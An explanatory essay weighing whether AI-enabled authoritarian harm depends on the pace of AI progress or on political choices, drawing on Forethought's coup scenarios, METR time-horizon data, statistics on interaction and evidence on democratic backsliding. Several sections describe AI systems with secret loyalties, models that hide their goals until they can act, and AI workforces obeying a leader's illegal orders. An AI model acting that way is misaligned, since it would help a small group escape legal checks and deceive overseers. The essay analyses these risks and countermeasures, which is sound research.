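# Whether AI-enabled authoritarian harm depends on capability speed or political choices

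## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

AI-enabled authoritarian harm is the use of artificial intelligence to repress political opponents, seize power, or weaken the institutions that hold a government in check. It can happen in a dictatorship, where the police use AI to find dissidents, and in a democracy, where similar tools may help a government evade the limits on its power. People who study the risk disagree about whether its size depends mainly on how fast AI improves, on what governments, companies and voters decide to do with it, or on how far it takes over the work of the people rulers depend on. If speed is the main cause, slowing AI development seems the obvious remedy. If those decisions are the main cause, surveillance law and the independence of judges deserve more of the effort, and work on them can start before AI improves further.

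### Two ways it could happen

The first case is a sudden seizure of power, which could end a democracy within days. The research organisation Forethought describes one version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A state in a tense stand-off with a rival buys AI-controlled robots to replace its human soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. In the rush, the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict. Later, the head of state gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out where human soldiers might have refused.

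Suppose an elected prime minister has a comfortable majority and a few AI tools that any large office could buy in 2026. One tool scans everything the country's journalists publish and flags passages that might support a defamation suit. Another uses years of court rulings to rank judges by how often they ruled against the government, which helps the government choose whom to transfer. Parliament passes the laws that allow these suits and transfers. Elections take place on schedule, and democracy ends gradually rather than on an identifiable day.

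Most of the second case needs no AI. Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) gives the example of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government in Turkey. In 2004 it revised the penal code so that prosecutors could charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities deemed controversial. A 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. After a 2014 law on judicial appointments, more than three thousand sitting judges lost their posts within six months. Another law let the national intelligence service collect data from any entity in Turkey without asking a court. At the time, people had to read what the service collected. AI models can now do much of that reading cheaply, which is roughly what AI adds to the second case.

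Without the advance in AI, the coup would not have happened, at least not in that form, but most of the prime minister's programme would have gone ahead. Political choices also contributed to the coup, because the robots reached the barracks after officials bought them and accepted a vague chain of command.

### Words for political decline

Democratic backsliding is a decline in the quality of a democracy's elections, liberties or checks on power, usually led by elected officials. Some sources call it autocratization; the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies*, which announces the latest yearly report of the university's V-Dem Institute, treats the two words as equivalent. Bermeo's wider definition covers any state-led weakening or removal of the institutions that sustain a democracy, including military coups. The narrower sense works better for questions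 about AI because it separates a coup carried out with robots from a decline led by an elected prime minister, and the two may well have different causes.

A definition this broad needs a threshold, since every democracy has disputes over voter registration or executive privilege. *Unwelcome Change* (Waldner and Lust, 2018) proposes counting a case as backsliding only if it damages at least two of three things: electoral competition, electoral participation, and accountability, meaning that officials must justify their actions and can be punished for breaking the rules. The imagined prime minister would probably meet this test, because harassing the press makes elections less competitive and purging judges weakens accountability.

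Democratic backsliding is harder to measure than to define. Waldner and Lust report that datasets agree well on how democratic a country is, with correlations of about 0.85, but poorly on whether it is becoming less democratic, where the average correlation among five indicators is only 0.33. One dataset records a move toward autocracy in under 3% of its cases and another in over 11%. Whether AI appears to make backsliding more common will therefore depend partly on which dataset a researcher uses.

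Executive aggrandizement is the most common route. An elected leader weakens courts, legislatures, media and agencies step by step while keeping elections in place. Bermeo stresses that the leader takes each step legally, by vote or decree, and so can claim a democratic mandate for every change. The process is slower than a coup and leaves the same leader in power.

Institutional erosion is a gradual loss of the ability of courts, legislatures, civil services and the press to restrain those in power. The term applies regardless of who caused the loss. Aggrandizement causes erosion, as it clearly did in Turkey. But a benefits agency could also hand its casework to a vendor's model to save money, let its experienced staff go, and find ten years later that none of its remaining staff are able to object to an unlawful instruction. That would be erosion without an aggrandizing leader, though it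 would make the agency easier for a later one to use.

These three terms, as they apply to democracies, do not cover repression inside an established autocracy. That repression is still authoritarian harm, and much of the evidence on AI and political control comes from autocracies.

### Level, speed and adoption

A phrase like "as AI advances" can mean at least three things. Capability level is what AI systems can do at a given time. Capability speed is how quickly that level rises. Adoption is how widely institutions use AI and for what purposes, and it can lag far behind capability level.

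The prime minister's programme requires only the 2026 level of AI capability and a government willing to use it. If every AI laboratory stopped work tomorrow, speed would fall to zero, but the programme would continue and might spread to other ministries. The robot coup requires both a higher level of capability and adoption. Forethought names three developments that would raise the risk of a coup: AI workforces loyal to a single leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. All three require AI much more capable than that of April 2025, and the first two also require governments, armies or other key institutions to deploy it. An army that kept human soldiers would block the route to a coup described above, however capable the available robots were.

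The speed of AI progress matters separately from the level of capability only if something else, such as making and testing rules, takes time. Suppose AI that can fully replace soldiers arrives in 2029 in one world and in 2045 in another. The level of capability on arrival is the same, but the slower world has had sixteen more years to decide who may command such machines and to find out whether the rules hold. Whether it would use those years well is a separate, political question.

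One current measure of speed is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for each model, showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks take humans longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model will usually finish much sooner.

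METR's widely shared plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. At that rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave a slower long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, or three- to fourfold growth a year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the plot with much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

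METR's estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including the attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, a possible bias that remains untested.

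None of this measures political effect. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designed them to be self-contained, with results that a program can check. Persuading a general to join a plot, or judging which newspaper to target first, is neither self-contained nor checkable in that way. In its January note, METR put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The November update added some tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

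Even within software, doubling the time horizon does not always represent the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. METR itself warns that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that people can hand over to AI.

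The larger gap is between capability and use, since the horizon would be the same whether a country's police bought no AI or bought it for everything. Political effects may also come in steps, and the doubling time alone doesn't show where those steps are. Once software transcribes phone calls well enough for a security service, a longer horizon adds little to that job. Running a battalion without officers might stay impossible through many doublings and then become possible within one.

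### What "depends on" can mean

Suppose someone knew the true probability that a particular democracy will lose its free elections within twenty years, for each combination of slow or fast AI progress and weak or strong safeguards, such as independent courts and legal limits on surveillance. The figures below are invented.

| | Slow AI | Fast AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | 4% | 8% |
| Weak safeguards | 20% | 40% |

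Fast AI doubles the risk in both rows, so a reader comparing ratios can correctly conclude that speed has the same effect whatever the politics. But fast AI adds 4 percentage points in the top row and 20 in the bottom row, so a reader comparing percentage points can also correctly conclude that weak safeguards make speed five times as dangerous.

Statisticians speak of an interaction when the effect of one cause depends on the level of another, and they have a test for each way of counting. On the additive scale, the test takes the risk with both causes present, subtracts the two risks with one cause present, and adds back the baseline:

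40 − 8 − 20 + 4 = 16 points

A result of zero would mean that the two effects simply add up. Here they would add up only if the bottom right cell read 24%, so there is a large interaction. On the multiplicative scale the test is a ratio:

(40 × 4) / (8 × 20) = 1

A result of 1 means that the two effects simply multiply, so there is no interaction.

This is a general feature of such tables. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, written mainly for epidemiologists, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) work through a table of the same shape with risks of 2%, 4%, 5% and 10%. They point out that if both causes have any effect, an interaction must show up on at least one of the two scales. Saying that AI speed and politics "interact" therefore means only that both matter.

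The choice of statistical method can determine whether an analyst finds an interaction, without anyone noticing. Logistic regression, a common tool for yes-or-no outcomes, uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the invented table, fast AI multiplies the odds by about 2.1 when safeguards are strong and by about 2.7 when they are weak, so an analyst using logistic regression would report an interaction that a colleague using risk ratios would not find. VanderWeele and Knol show that the two methods nearly agree for rare outcomes, but the table's 40% risk is too high for that to apply.

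Percentage points are usually a better guide than ratios for deciding what to do. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025) make this case for medicine in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, using an example from VanderWeele and Knol. A drug multiplies the chance of a cure by 2.5 in two groups of patients, but a hundred doses would cure three extra people in one group and six in the other, because the second group has a higher cure rate without the drug. A doctor with only a hundred doses couldn't tell from the ratio which group would benefit more.

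The same reasoning applies to the invented table, where stronger safeguards remove 16 percentage points of risk if AI progress is slow and 32 if it is fast. Someone who expects fast progress therefore has more reason to work on courts and surveillance law. People who treat speed and politics as rival explanations can easily miss this. The conclusion holds only while the numbers follow this doubling pattern, which they can't do at high risks because a probability of 60% can't double.

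People mostly argue about which cause is larger, but the answer depends on which speeds and safeguards the table compares, even if the world works the same way. In the current table, safeguards seem to matter more, since moving from strong to weak multiplies the risk by five, while moving from slow to fast only doubles it. If the table also included very fast AI, with a risk of 24% under strong safeguards, the full range of speed would multiply the risk by six. Suppose instead that the table kept its original speeds but compared strong safeguards with slightly weaker ones, under which the risk is 6% for slow AI and 12% for fast. The difference in safeguards would then multiply the risk by only 1.5, and speed would be the larger cause.

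Researchers face the same choice of range when they pick what to compare. A study of many countries in a single year covers very different political systems, from Denmark's to North Korea's, while the best AI in the world is much the same for all of them. It is likely to find that politics matters a great deal, and it can show little about speed. A scenario exercise that asks what happens to one country if very advanced AI arrives in 2028 or in 2040 has the opposite bias, because it varies speed much more than politics. A finding that either cause dominates may therefore reflect how much each one varied in the study.

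The table also treats speed and safeguards as if someone could set them separately. Real governments affect speed, for instance through subsidies or controls on computer chips, and fast progress may weaken safeguards if judges and legislators cannot keep up with what they are meant to oversee. Here, "political choices" means decisions by governments, parties, officials, companies and voters about who may use AI, for what, and under whose oversight. The term excludes decisions to slow AI development. Those are political too, but they would reduce the risk by way of speed, and counting them as evidence for the importance of politics would make that view true by definition.

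### The three positions

On one view, the risk depends mainly on how fast AI progresses, because a rapid jump in capability could let a small group take power, in what Forethought calls an AI-enabled coup, before laws and rivals catch up. On a second, it depends mainly on political choices, because leaders were dismantling democracies well before they had capable AI, and the same tools do far less damage where courts, parties and voters still constrain the people using them. On a third, the danger grows as AI replaces the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers have always needed, even if the replacement takes decades. Proponents of this view call such a slow loss of human influence gradual disempowerment. The two-by-two table leaves out this third cause, since a country could reach the same degree of replacement quickly or slowly.

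## The case that fast AI progress drives the risk

A president who wants to jail the opposition needs police officers to make the arrests, officials to draw up the charges and soldiers who will not intervene, and any of these people can refuse. In Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do this work instead, so a small group or even one person could seize control of a country with little human help. They think this could happen in established democracies as well as in dictatorships. The speed of AI progress matters here if such AI might arrive before anyone has found another safeguard to replace people's ability to refuse.

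### Why coups need cooperation

Davidson distinguished military coups from executive coups in a 2025 podcast interview, Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers seize power suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, a head of state who took office lawfully keeps expanding their own power until no effective checks remain. His example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He thinks mature democracies resist military coups well but executive coups less well, and he cites Hungary as a recent example of this weakness.

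Whether a military coup succeeds depends on what soldiers expect of one another. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting their own side, so they tend to back whoever seems to be winning. A minority of an army can therefore prevail if the rest believe it already has. The same tendency protects a country whose soldiers all expect one another to obey the constitution, as Davidson believes American soldiers do. Winning over the army isn't always enough. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where discontent spread so widely after a military coup that the new rulers handed power back to a more democratic government.

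An executive coup takes longer and needs more helpers. The leader has to give them a cause to rally behind, which rules out the most brazen moves. Officials can also obstruct the leader. In a 2026 interview, Gultasli's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson gave the example of a president who orders mass surveillance of doubtful legality. Officials would probably question the order and delay carrying it out.

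### Which checks AI could remove

The most direct threat is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. Human staff can withdraw their loyalty, whereas developers could build AI systems to obey a single person whatever the order. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces AI systems for the whole executive branch and insists that they put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let the plan go ahead. The resignations would normally leave the president short of staff, but in this scenario more AI systems replace the officials who leave.

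Forethought does not expect such obedience by default, because government and military systems will attract scrutiny and many people will press for them to follow the law. But leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient systems, even when they aren't planning a coup. In another of the scenarios, engineers at an AI company ask for ethical limits on a system that will replace senior staff, and managers refuse because the limits would slow the work. The resulting system will follow any legal instruction, including some that could later help someone take power.

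AI systems with secret loyalties would defeat a different check, the person who finds out and objects. Any member of a human conspiracy may talk, but an AI system that covertly serves one person avoids that risk if the staff who might have noticed are already gone. Forethought considers company leaders the most likely source of this danger and notes that researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Testing might catch a hidden loyalty before an army deployed the system, but it would be less reliable if the developer's technology were far ahead of the inspectors'. A rule that military AI should do nothing in a constitutional crisis would not be a complete defence either because, as Davidson told Filan, a small share of disloyal systems could be enough if all the others stood aside.

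Exclusive access to advanced AI would make a leader harder to resist. In an executive coup, a leader usually spends years manoeuvring against courts, parties and agencies that resist. If only one side had AI that was far better than any human at strategy, law and persuasion, the contest would be badly unequal even if every judge and journalist kept their job. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run between one and ten billion copies of a human-level system, if AI used computation as efficiently as the brain does. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, about five times as many as a full-time employee, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. That figure depends heavily on the efficiency assumption, but even a thousandth of it would be 5 to 50 million workers.

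Forethought's summary of the report compares an AI-enabled coup, in which AI seizes power for the small group that controls it, with the more familiar fear that a superhuman AI with its own aims might seize power for itself. If such a coup happened in the country with the most advanced AI, the group might go on to dominate the rest of the world.

### What speed adds

The argument so far doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. In a December 2025 podcast interview, Hadshar told Qureshi that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level forever. That claim is about the level of capability, and many people who doubt that speed matters would accept it. Some of them go further. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), for example, argues that people could lose their influence through slow, incremental replacement alone.

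The case for speed therefore needs its own mechanism. The usual candidate is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. Davidson distinguishes several feedback loops that could drive one. Better AI could design better chips or help manufacture more of them, but new factories and data centres take months or years to build. Better AI could also improve the software companies use to train and run AI, which requires no construction. He told Gultasli that the software loop might compress ten years of progress into one.

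Such a jump would widen the gap between the leading project and everyone else. Rivals might catch up quickly, which *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists as one possible outcome after somebody builds AI with general human-level ability. But even if the delay between leader and follower stays constant, the gap in capability can vary greatly. Suppose two companies are six months apart, and each one's progress becomes ten times faster for a year once its AI can do the research. The invented figures below measure progress in years at the old pace, starting when the leader speeds up.

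| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 years |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 years |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 5 years |
| 18 | 10.5 | 10 | 0.5 years |

The follower reaches each stage at most six months after the leader, so the lead does not grow in calendar time. In capability, the lead grows tenfold, stays there for half a year and then closes. If progress had only doubled in pace, the gap would have peaked at one year of progress at the original pace. This is the clearest sense in which speed itself adds risk. Whether the larger lead matters depends on what the leader can do while it lasts, and on whether the leader uses that time to keep the follower from catching up. The calculation also assumes that the leader can't buy or steal its way further ahead and that the follower can't copy the leader's methods.

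Rivalry between companies also only partly protects the public. Forethought considers the risk much higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several because a company head or senior official could exploit their position in any of them. Ten firms with equally good AI would keep one another in check to some extent, but they might not give the same systems to a parliamentary committee or a newspaper.

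Wider access to AI could help here. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes two scenarios, one of which resembles *1984*. In the other, AI spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally, so citizens could check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements. That would make the prime minister's slow programme of aggrandizement harder to hide. It would do less against someone with private access to much stronger systems, because the gap between the two sides matters as well as what ordinary people have.

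Governments can also stop capabilities from spreading. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the AI company Anthropic's two most advanced models. To comply, Anthropic shut the models off for every customer until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. The episode makes exclusive access easier to imagine, though it had nothing to do with a coup. It also shows a government overruling a company, which is a political decision rather than a result of fast AI progress.

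### Less time to adapt

Laws, courts and legislatures work at roughly the pace they did before AI. Hadshar told Qureshi that checks on power evolved over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities, and that nobody should assume they will carry over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a century of change happening in a decade. It describes one part of the problem as asymmetric acceleration, in which some things speed up and others don't.

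Davidson compares AI with social media. Facebook took one or two decades to reshape public life, and many people think regulation still came too late and did too little. An intelligence explosion might leave regulators a year or two to respond. He notes that the European Union's AI Act required extensive consultation, which he approves of in principle, and that the US Congress has passed little meaningful AI regulation.

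Forethought recommends that governments write rules against partisan uses of their own AI, buy military systems from several suppliers, and make sure that no single person can direct enough of them to stage a coup. It also recommends that legislatures hire people who understand the technology, and that companies audit their models, including the data and code behind them, for secret loyalties and share powerful capabilities with several independent groups. All of this has to be ready by the time AI can meaningfully help someone take power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that countermeasures could bring the risk very low if work starts at once, so by their account fast progress is dangerous largely because it leaves less time to prepare. Slower progress would help only if countries used the extra time to act on the recommendations.

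Fast AI progress could also give leaders a respectable reason to concentrate power. Davidson asked Gultasli to imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Falklands conflict with democratic governments moving ten times more slowly relative to events. A week of negotiation would in effect take more than two months. Voters might well prefer to hand authority to one trusted leader who could act quickly, which Davidson calls extremely dangerous. He would rather use AI within democratic institutions, for instance to draft an arms agreement between two governments within a day, and leave the final decision to people. If that worked, the institutions would speed up too, and the pace of AI progress would matter less. But parliaments and courts would have to adopt AI about as fast as the executive does, and there is no guarantee that they would.

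A more basic objection is that almost everyone would lose if a few people took control, including some of today's elites and people at AI companies that are not in the lead, so one might expect them to join forces to prevent it. Hadshar takes this objection seriously but gives several reasons why cooperation might fail, the first of which is speed. War or mass unemployment could also distract the public, the most influential people might grow too rich to object, and elections could continue while the important decisions moved elsewhere. A faster transition would probably make the distraction worse, but buying off the elite could work at any speed.

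### Less warning

Davidson thinks the visibility of data centres forces a public argument about AI built on new hardware, and he points out that American communities are already resisting new data centres. Software progress is much less visible. A company could improve its algorithms very quickly on the chips it already has, and outsiders might not understand what was happening. It might also keep its best systems to itself, because serving customers uses chips that could otherwise be used for AI research.

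Anthropic trained Claude Mythos mainly as a software engineer, and it turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking. At the time of the interview with Gultasli, the company had reportedly kept the model from wide release for that reason. Davidson worries that either caution or competition could leave a few hundred or a few thousand people controlling a powerful technology that the rest of society barely knows about. His preferred remedy is to require companies to disclose more about how they train and test their systems, a modest measure that a legislature could pass without slowing AI.

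Secrecy has limits, however, because military force requires hardware, which Davidson describes as slow to build and easy to see. That presumably applies to robots and drones as much as data centres. A company with a powerful new model but no army would still need someone to manufacture robots and drones, or a state that had already automated its forces. Fast, hidden progress in software therefore seems more dangerous as an aid to political manoeuvre than as a route to sudden military force, at least while most soldiers are human.

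### If adoption is slow

A wider objection rests on the same point: that institutions take years to adopt new technology, so a jump in capability would not become a jump in power. This objection is serious for AI workforces loyal to a leader, which are no use until an army or a ministry deploys them. Forethought accepts that militaries will be cautious and that full automation will take time, but replies that rivalry between states may push militaries to move faster.

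Some governments seem eager to replace officials with AI. According to Gunitsky, Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials or slightly more, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. A Chinese example suggests that officials may resist such promises. A system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The bureaucrats it monitored pressured local governments, which began to roll it back in 2019. A ruler who wants to automate the state needs officials' help, and they can refuse to adopt AI just as they can refuse an illegal order.

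Gunitsky, who developed his argument with the security expert Bruce Schneier, doubts that even successful automation would free a ruler from dependence on others. Engineers would still have to build, maintain and retrain the systems. They could decide which threats the ruler sees, or delay a warning by a few hours during a revolt, and the ruler wouldn't have the expertise to notice. Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad, as the Emirates plan to do with a data centre that the American firms OpenAI and Oracle will operate.

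This argument is strong for AI that needs engineers, and Gunitsky limits it to the foreseeable future. An intelligence explosion would by definition involve AI that does the work of AI engineers. The ruler might then no longer need engineers, the last group he depends on, and their refusal could no longer stop him. The disagreement is largely about timing, and evidence on how long AI systems can run and repair themselves without expert staff would help settle it. A country that had automated its army before AI could replace its engineers would be in the most danger, because it would already have given up the check of soldiers who can refuse orders and would then lose the same check from its engineers.

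### How soon, and how likely

Davidson told Gultasli that there was "perhaps around a 50 percent chance" of an intelligence explosion within the next five years. This is the judgment of one researcher who has spent years on the question and who says people around him in San Francisco almost take the possibility for granted. His estimate is only for very fast progress and does not include the chance of a coup. He later gave similar odds that bottlenecks would not stop the software loop. He did not say whether the first figure already accounted for bottlenecks, so multiplying the two to get 25% would be a mistake.

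*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post from Forethought's newsletter in November, gives the most specific figure for the political outcome. It estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. For someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the estimate adds 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk, on top of any risk from scenarios where either assumption fails.

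The outcome is extreme enough to exclude a ruling party of ten thousand people that used AI to end free elections permanently, as well as another case like Hungary. But the figure covers the whole future of humanity, so even a small part of it would be alarming. The ranges around the figure are wide. They combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a judgment into parts can expose inconsistencies, but the parts are still estimates.

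More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes involving only a company leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. nonplus rates them lower mainly because the company's own government can watch the company's power grow and step in.

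At first sight this favours the political view. If superintelligence arrives and heads of government are the main danger, much depends on who holds office, what the law lets them do with AI and whether companies agree to help. The alliance between a president and an AI company is a political choice on both sides, and a country could pass laws that make such an alliance harder, however fast AI progresses.

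The estimate can't show that speed is unimportant, though, because it doesn't separate fast progress from slow. "This century" includes a world that reaches superintelligence in 2029 after one year of rapid progress and one that gets there in 2090 after decades of steady work. Separate estimates for those two worlds would be much more informative. If they were 35% and 10%, speed would matter a great deal, even if most routes in both worlds involved a head of government.

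Speed would probably affect the routes differently. A government that notices in time can hold back a company acting alone, but a fast, hidden advance in software would weaken that protection, so the 8% for this route would probably rise in the faster world. An autocracy's chance of overtaking the democracies depends on relative speed. It could win because it sped up or because the democracies slowed down, which is a problem for any proposal to slow AI in democracies alone. A president who already commands the army and has a willing company as a partner depends less on surprise, but the partnership would still achieve more with a five-year lead in AI than with a six-month one.

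### Disruption and the angry voter

Fast progress could also lead to authoritarian rule through elections. In *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire*, a French essay on AI populism, Matthew Botvinick (2026) argues that anger at AI could bring to power people who would use AI to dominate everyone else. Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, welcomes the new public interest in AI safety in the United States and wants federal law to prevent a race to the bottom. But he worries that so much of the debate has turned into plain indignation at data centres and company bosses.

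He says one theme dominated the 2026 midterm campaign, that a few corrupt oligarchs control the government and impose their will on "real Americans". His main example is an event in Washington on 15 September, where the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon spoke one after the other. This is evidence that resentment of AI crosses party lines. It doesn't establish that the resentment helps authoritarians in particular, since the same voters could elect people who want stricter rules for AI companies and stronger courts to enforce them.

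The link between the speed of AI progress and authoritarian harm is plausible but largely untested. Workers can retrain or retire if job losses are spread over thirty years, but if the losses come within three, they may look for someone to blame. A politician who promises to crush the oligarchs may then ask for emergency powers to do it. Once in office, that politician would inherit whatever AI the state already had, including any system that obeyed the head of government without question.

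Unlike a sudden coup, this route takes time. People have to feel the disruption, find a candidate and wait for an election, so an explosion in AI capabilities that lasted twelve months would be over before most democracies next voted. Backlash is more likely to matter if AI advances quickly for five or ten years, disrupting people's lives while leaving them time to vote in response. The outcome then depends on which candidates the parties choose and what powers the winner inherits.

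## The case that political decisions drive the risk

An elected leader who wants to escape the limits on the office usually needs other people's help. A law that changes how a country appoints judges, for example, needs a majority in parliament to pass it and someone to apply it. Bermeo showed how leaders use such lawful steps to weaken one institution after another, as Erdoğan did in Turkey. At each step, legislators can vote against the leader, judges can strike the law down, officials can delay applying it, and voters can choose someone else. On this view, the damage AI does depends more on whether these people go along with the leader than on how fast AI improves.

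### How elected leaders take control

Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, compared 22 cases of backsliding with 13 in which voters elected leaders of doubtful loyalty to the constitution but democracy held. Such leaders tend to rise in polarised societies, where many separate disagreements have merged into one conflict between "us" and "them". Those who went on to damage democracy mostly did so through the legislature. In 14 of the 16 cases that Kaufman studied earlier with Stephan Haggard, the ruling party and its allies controlled the legislature and used it to subordinate the courts and independent agencies. Mexico's ruling party did much the same more recently, amending the constitution to gain more control over the electoral council and the Supreme Court.

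Leaders without a reliable majority got much less done. Andrej Babiš governed Czechia with a minority coalition from 2017 to 2021. Parliament rejected his government's plan to abolish the Senate and to adopt voting rules that would have improved his chance of winning a majority. In Colombia, President Álvaro Uribe never had the support of more than about 40% of congress. He had to weaken a plan to expand his powers, and he eventually gave up on a third term.

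Twenty of the 22 backsliding governments held a majority of seats at some point, compared with three of the 13 others. The table gives each group's averages. Its last column uses a scale from 0 to 4, where a score below 2 means the high court has little or no independence.

| Outcome | Ruling party's largest share of seats | Court independence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Backslid and became authoritarian (12) | 66% | 0.8 |
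| Backslid but stayed democratic (10) | 57% | 1.8 |
| Avoided backsliding, Eastern Europe (5) | 45% | 3.1 |
| Avoided backsliding, Latin America (8) | 35% | 2.7 |

(Kaufman prints the first court average as 0.07, but his twelve country scores average 0.77.)

The court scores are weaker evidence than they look because researchers count capturing the courts as part of backsliding, so a low score at the end partly restates the outcome. A statistical study that Kaufman cites avoids some of this circularity because it covered only democracies already in decline. It found that those with more independent courts were more likely to survive, even after allowing for wealth, the age of the democracy and whether its neighbours were democratic.

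The seat shares are better evidence, but they are also flawed. Some leaders won their biggest majorities after they had already tilted the elections in their favor, and Venezuela's ruling party took every seat in 2005 because the opposition boycotted the vote. The gap between the first two rows also shrinks from nine points to four without Brazil, where the president's party held only a tenth of the seats. A large majority makes it easier for a leader to capture the state, but it doesn't determine whether the leader will succeed.

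Polarisation alone doesn't explain why democratic backsliding occurred in Hungary and Poland but not in Bulgaria, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia, where polarisation was almost as severe.

A ruling party can also split. The Dominican Republic's constitutional court scored only 1.0 for independence, yet it ruled against President Danilo Medina's bid for a third term because a rival faction of his party controlled the court. Opposition legislators and rebels from the ruling party then voted down a constitutional amendment that would have overturned the ruling. A forecaster who looked only at the court's score would not have predicted this outcome.

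These decisions also have slower social causes. Kaufman draws on the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who argue that economic development creates large companies, cities and a middle class with resources of their own, which makes it hard for any leader to monopolise power. They make an exception for rich oil states, where wealth and power stay concentrated in a few hands. AI could concentrate wealth in a similar way if it led to an economy that needed few workers.

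### The latest measurements

The V-Dem Institute asks more than 4,200 experts to rate the political institutions of countries around the world. Using these ratings, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 44 countries in decline in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005, and only 18 improving. A country counts as declining if a run of small yearly falls lowers its electoral democracy score by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the total includes autocracies that became harsher. Of the 28 countries that were democracies when their decline began, 15 no longer are.

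The methods are similar across most of the 44 countries. Governments increased media censorship in 32 of them and repression of civic groups in 30. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators say in a commentary printed with the report that some of its conclusions about the global decline are overstated, but they stand behind the data.

The fall in the United States was unusually fast. Its score for liberal democracy, which covers elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive, went from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Most of the fall came in 2025, Donald Trump's first year back in office, when the score dropped by 24% and the country's rank slipped from 20th to 51st of 179. A decline of this size took Viktor Orbán more than four years in Hungary and Narendra Modi about ten in India. Since 2000, V-Dem has recorded only six larger falls in a single year. Five followed military coups,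 and the sixth followed a Tunisian president's seizure of extra powers.

Congress's ability to constrain the president fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61. The Republican majority let the administration cancel or redirect money that Congress had approved, and it rarely investigated the executive. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. He also fired inspectors general, the officials who look for waste and abuse inside government, at 17 or more agencies. Freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. The score for the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

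Nord and colleagues found elections largely unaffected, partly because of how V-Dem scores them. Its experts rate most features of an election only in years when one takes place, so the 2025 figures still describe the vote of November 2024 and can't reflect any later change.

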